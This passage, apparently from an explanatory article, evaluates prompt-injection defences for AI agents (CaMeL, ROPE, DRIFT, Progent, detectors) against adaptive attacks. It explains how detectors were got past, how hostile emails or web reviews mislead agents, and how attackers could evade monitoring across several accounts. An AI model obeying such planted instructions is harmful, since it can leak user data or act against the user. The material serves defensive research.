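| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
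| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The last four defences limit what the agent can do instead of looking for suspicious text. Progent works out from the user's request which tool calls to allow, and DRIFT plans a sequence of actions and checks the agent's behaviour against it. CaMeL and ROPE track where the information in each tool call came from.

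AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues made it produce something new each time. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the fairer measure of a defence.

Ma and colleagues report no confidence intervals and say they draw conclusions only from large differences. The increase in successful attacks against PIGuard, from none to about 109 in 389, is large. But they also write that AutoDojo more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT on every model, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 that increase was from one case to six. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%, or more if we account for the same 21 goals recurring throughout the test.

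The choice of model mattered more than most of the defences. With no defence, AutoDojo succeeded in 8.7% of cases against GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. These low rates don't prove that the two models are robust. The older GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack completely, but Nasr's stronger attacker succeeded against it in 75% of cases.

Success also depended on how much the user's request left open. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything and in 54.2% when it told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure comes from only four user tasks, but it makes sense that an agent told to follow a document would be easier to mislead through that document.

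### How CaMeL handles a request

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that making models more robust will never be enough. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and having the surrounding software enforce the limits. Google DeepMind's CaMeL is designed this way.

Willison explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles it as follows:

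1. A *privileged* model reads the request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program fetches the last email, gets an address from it and sends the reminder there.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. A *quarantined* model, which can't call any tools, reads the email and returns an address. The software gives the address the same label as the email.
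4. Before sending anything, the software checks its rules. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it cannot forward anything, and the program has no step that does so. If the instruction instead makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, the label causes the software to stop and check. An earlier design by Willison had two models but no labels, so it could have sent the reminder to the attacker.

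CaMeL reduces c(s) in the loss formula, the harm that follows when the model misjudges hostile text. An attacker can still make the model read such text as often as before, but rewording it doesn't help much, because the software doesn't evaluate the wording.

### What CaMeL costs

The privileged model has to plan without seeing any of the data, which rules out many ordinary tasks. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the privileged model can't write the program without reading the list. In the AutoDojo tests, agents with CaMeL completed between 39% and 68% as many tasks as agents without it, depending on the model.

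Two other evaluations found similar drawbacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo, where none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) also measured a completion rate of about 30%, and found that CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 2.60 million for Progent and 2.37 million for DRIFT. Both papers propose rival defences, and their versions of CaMeL may not have been as well set up as the original. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67% on the same benchmark and attributes the figure to CaMeL's designers. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, generally found smaller performance losses with the strongest models.

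Someone also has to write and maintain the rules for every tool. If CaMeL requires approval too often, users may start approving everything without reading it, which would give the attacker another way to attack.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because its plan doesn't depend on untrusted text, so their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. They suggest testing such defences on tasks where the agent's next step does depend on what it reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found a weakness in such tasks in a similar design for agents that operate a computer screen. The program has to include branches for what might appear on the screen, and hostile content can steer it into a branch the attacker prefers, even though the planner wrote every step. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of larger models.

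### ROPE

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover some of the lost usefulness by letting the agent change its plan as it works and restricting only the sensitive details of its actions, such as who receives a payment. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and decides which sources may supply each sensitive detail. These can be the request itself, a sender the user named whose identity the email system has verified, or the user's own records. When the agent tries to act, ordinary software checks that each sensitive detail appears, complete and unaltered, in a permitted source.

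For example, a user asked an agent to download a document from a link that Lily had emailed, summarise it, and send her the summary. DRIFT planned from the request alone and guessed Lily's address, so it rejected her real address and sent the summary to the wrong one. ROPE accepted both the link and the address because they came from Lily's verified email.

The ROPE paper proves that rewording untrusted text can't change whether the software accepts a given detail. The proof assumes that the email system verifies senders correctly and that the developers have listed every sensitive detail. Hostile text might still lead the agent to pick the wrong recipient from several permitted ones, or influence details that ROPE leaves free, such as the wording of an email. ROPE would also reject a restricted account number taken from a file, because anyone might have edited the file, even if the user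 had asked the agent to pay the bill in it.

Ma and colleagues report that the fixed attack succeeded against ROPE in at most 0.3% of cases on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with tasks that require the agent to replan. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks under ROPE, 46.7% with no defence and 18.3% under DRIFT. It completed none under CaMeL, perhaps partly because CaMeL needs extensive rules for each set of tools.

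The evidence for ROPE is less independent than it looks, because four of its five designers also worked on AutoDojo. The two papers also disagree. In the AutoDojo paper, the fixed attack succeeded against ROPE in 2.1% of cases on the same benchmark with the same model, and in 15.2% of AgentDojo's chat tasks. Different settings might explain the 2.1% figure, but the 15.2% rate is hard to reconcile with near-perfect security.

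### Training against a simulated attacker

Developers can also train a defence against an attacker that keeps learning, as researchers did with KataGo over nine rounds. The aim is to choose the defence d that minimises

the maximum of success(a, d) over all possible attacks a.

A best response would achieve this maximum, but nobody can calculate it for language. Training therefore has to use the strongest attack an automated method can find, which may leave the defence open to attacks the method misses.

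Data Sentinel trained its detector in roughly this way. The detector asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and blocks the text if the model fails. Its designers reported that it missed almost no attacks, including some that adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues trained their own attacking model against it and got past it in every case, although they tried only two tasks.

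They allow that such training may still be useful. In image recognition, they note, adversarial training gave meaningful robustness only when developers searched for new attacks throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack they included. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable than attacks on image classifiers, so language models are harder to train well this way.

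Ma and colleagues think that training a detector on AutoDojo's attacks would be worthwhile, but point out that an attacker could run AutoDojo again against the new detector. They did not try this, so it is unclear whether repeated rounds would make new attacks harder to find.

### Whether the attacker always moves last

Ma and colleagues argue that detectors are in a weak position because the attacker "always moves last". This is true in a benchmark, where the defence is fixed and failed attempts carry no penalty. A company running a live agent can limit attempts, watch for them and change its defences.

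A limit on attempts would have to be very low to stop attacks like these. When Nasr's automated attack succeeded, it typically needed 13 attempts against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46 against the same model with PIGuard. The highest figure for any combination of model and defence was 110. AutoDojo needed even fewer attempts, succeeding against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini in 26.0% of cases after two rounds of revision, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. An attacker can also spread attempts over several accounts, much as spammers used test accounts at Hotmail.

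Monitoring could do more, because failed attempts can give an attacker away. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the account blocked with probability d. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

If p is 2% and d is 10%, the chance is about 17%. Raising d to 50% cuts it to about 4%, but an attacker with ten separate accounts would still have a 33% chance of succeeding with at least one. The formula assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures, so it understates the risk when they do. It also doesn't apply to attackers who practise on their own copy of an openly available model, where nobody can watch them.

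Developers sometimes gain a temporary advantage by updating their defences. An attacker who plants text on a web page has to wait for an agent to read it, and in the meantime the developer may switch to a defence the text wasn't designed to beat. The advantage lasts until the attacker sees that the text has stopped working and revises it. Developers also have to check that each update doesn't block too much legitimate text.

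Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker, because many agents can read the same page. AutoDojo's success rate against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 is 1.8%. At that rate, if 10,000 agents read a hostile hotel review, 180 would obey it. Willison makes the same point about detectors, writing that "99% is a failing grade" in application security.
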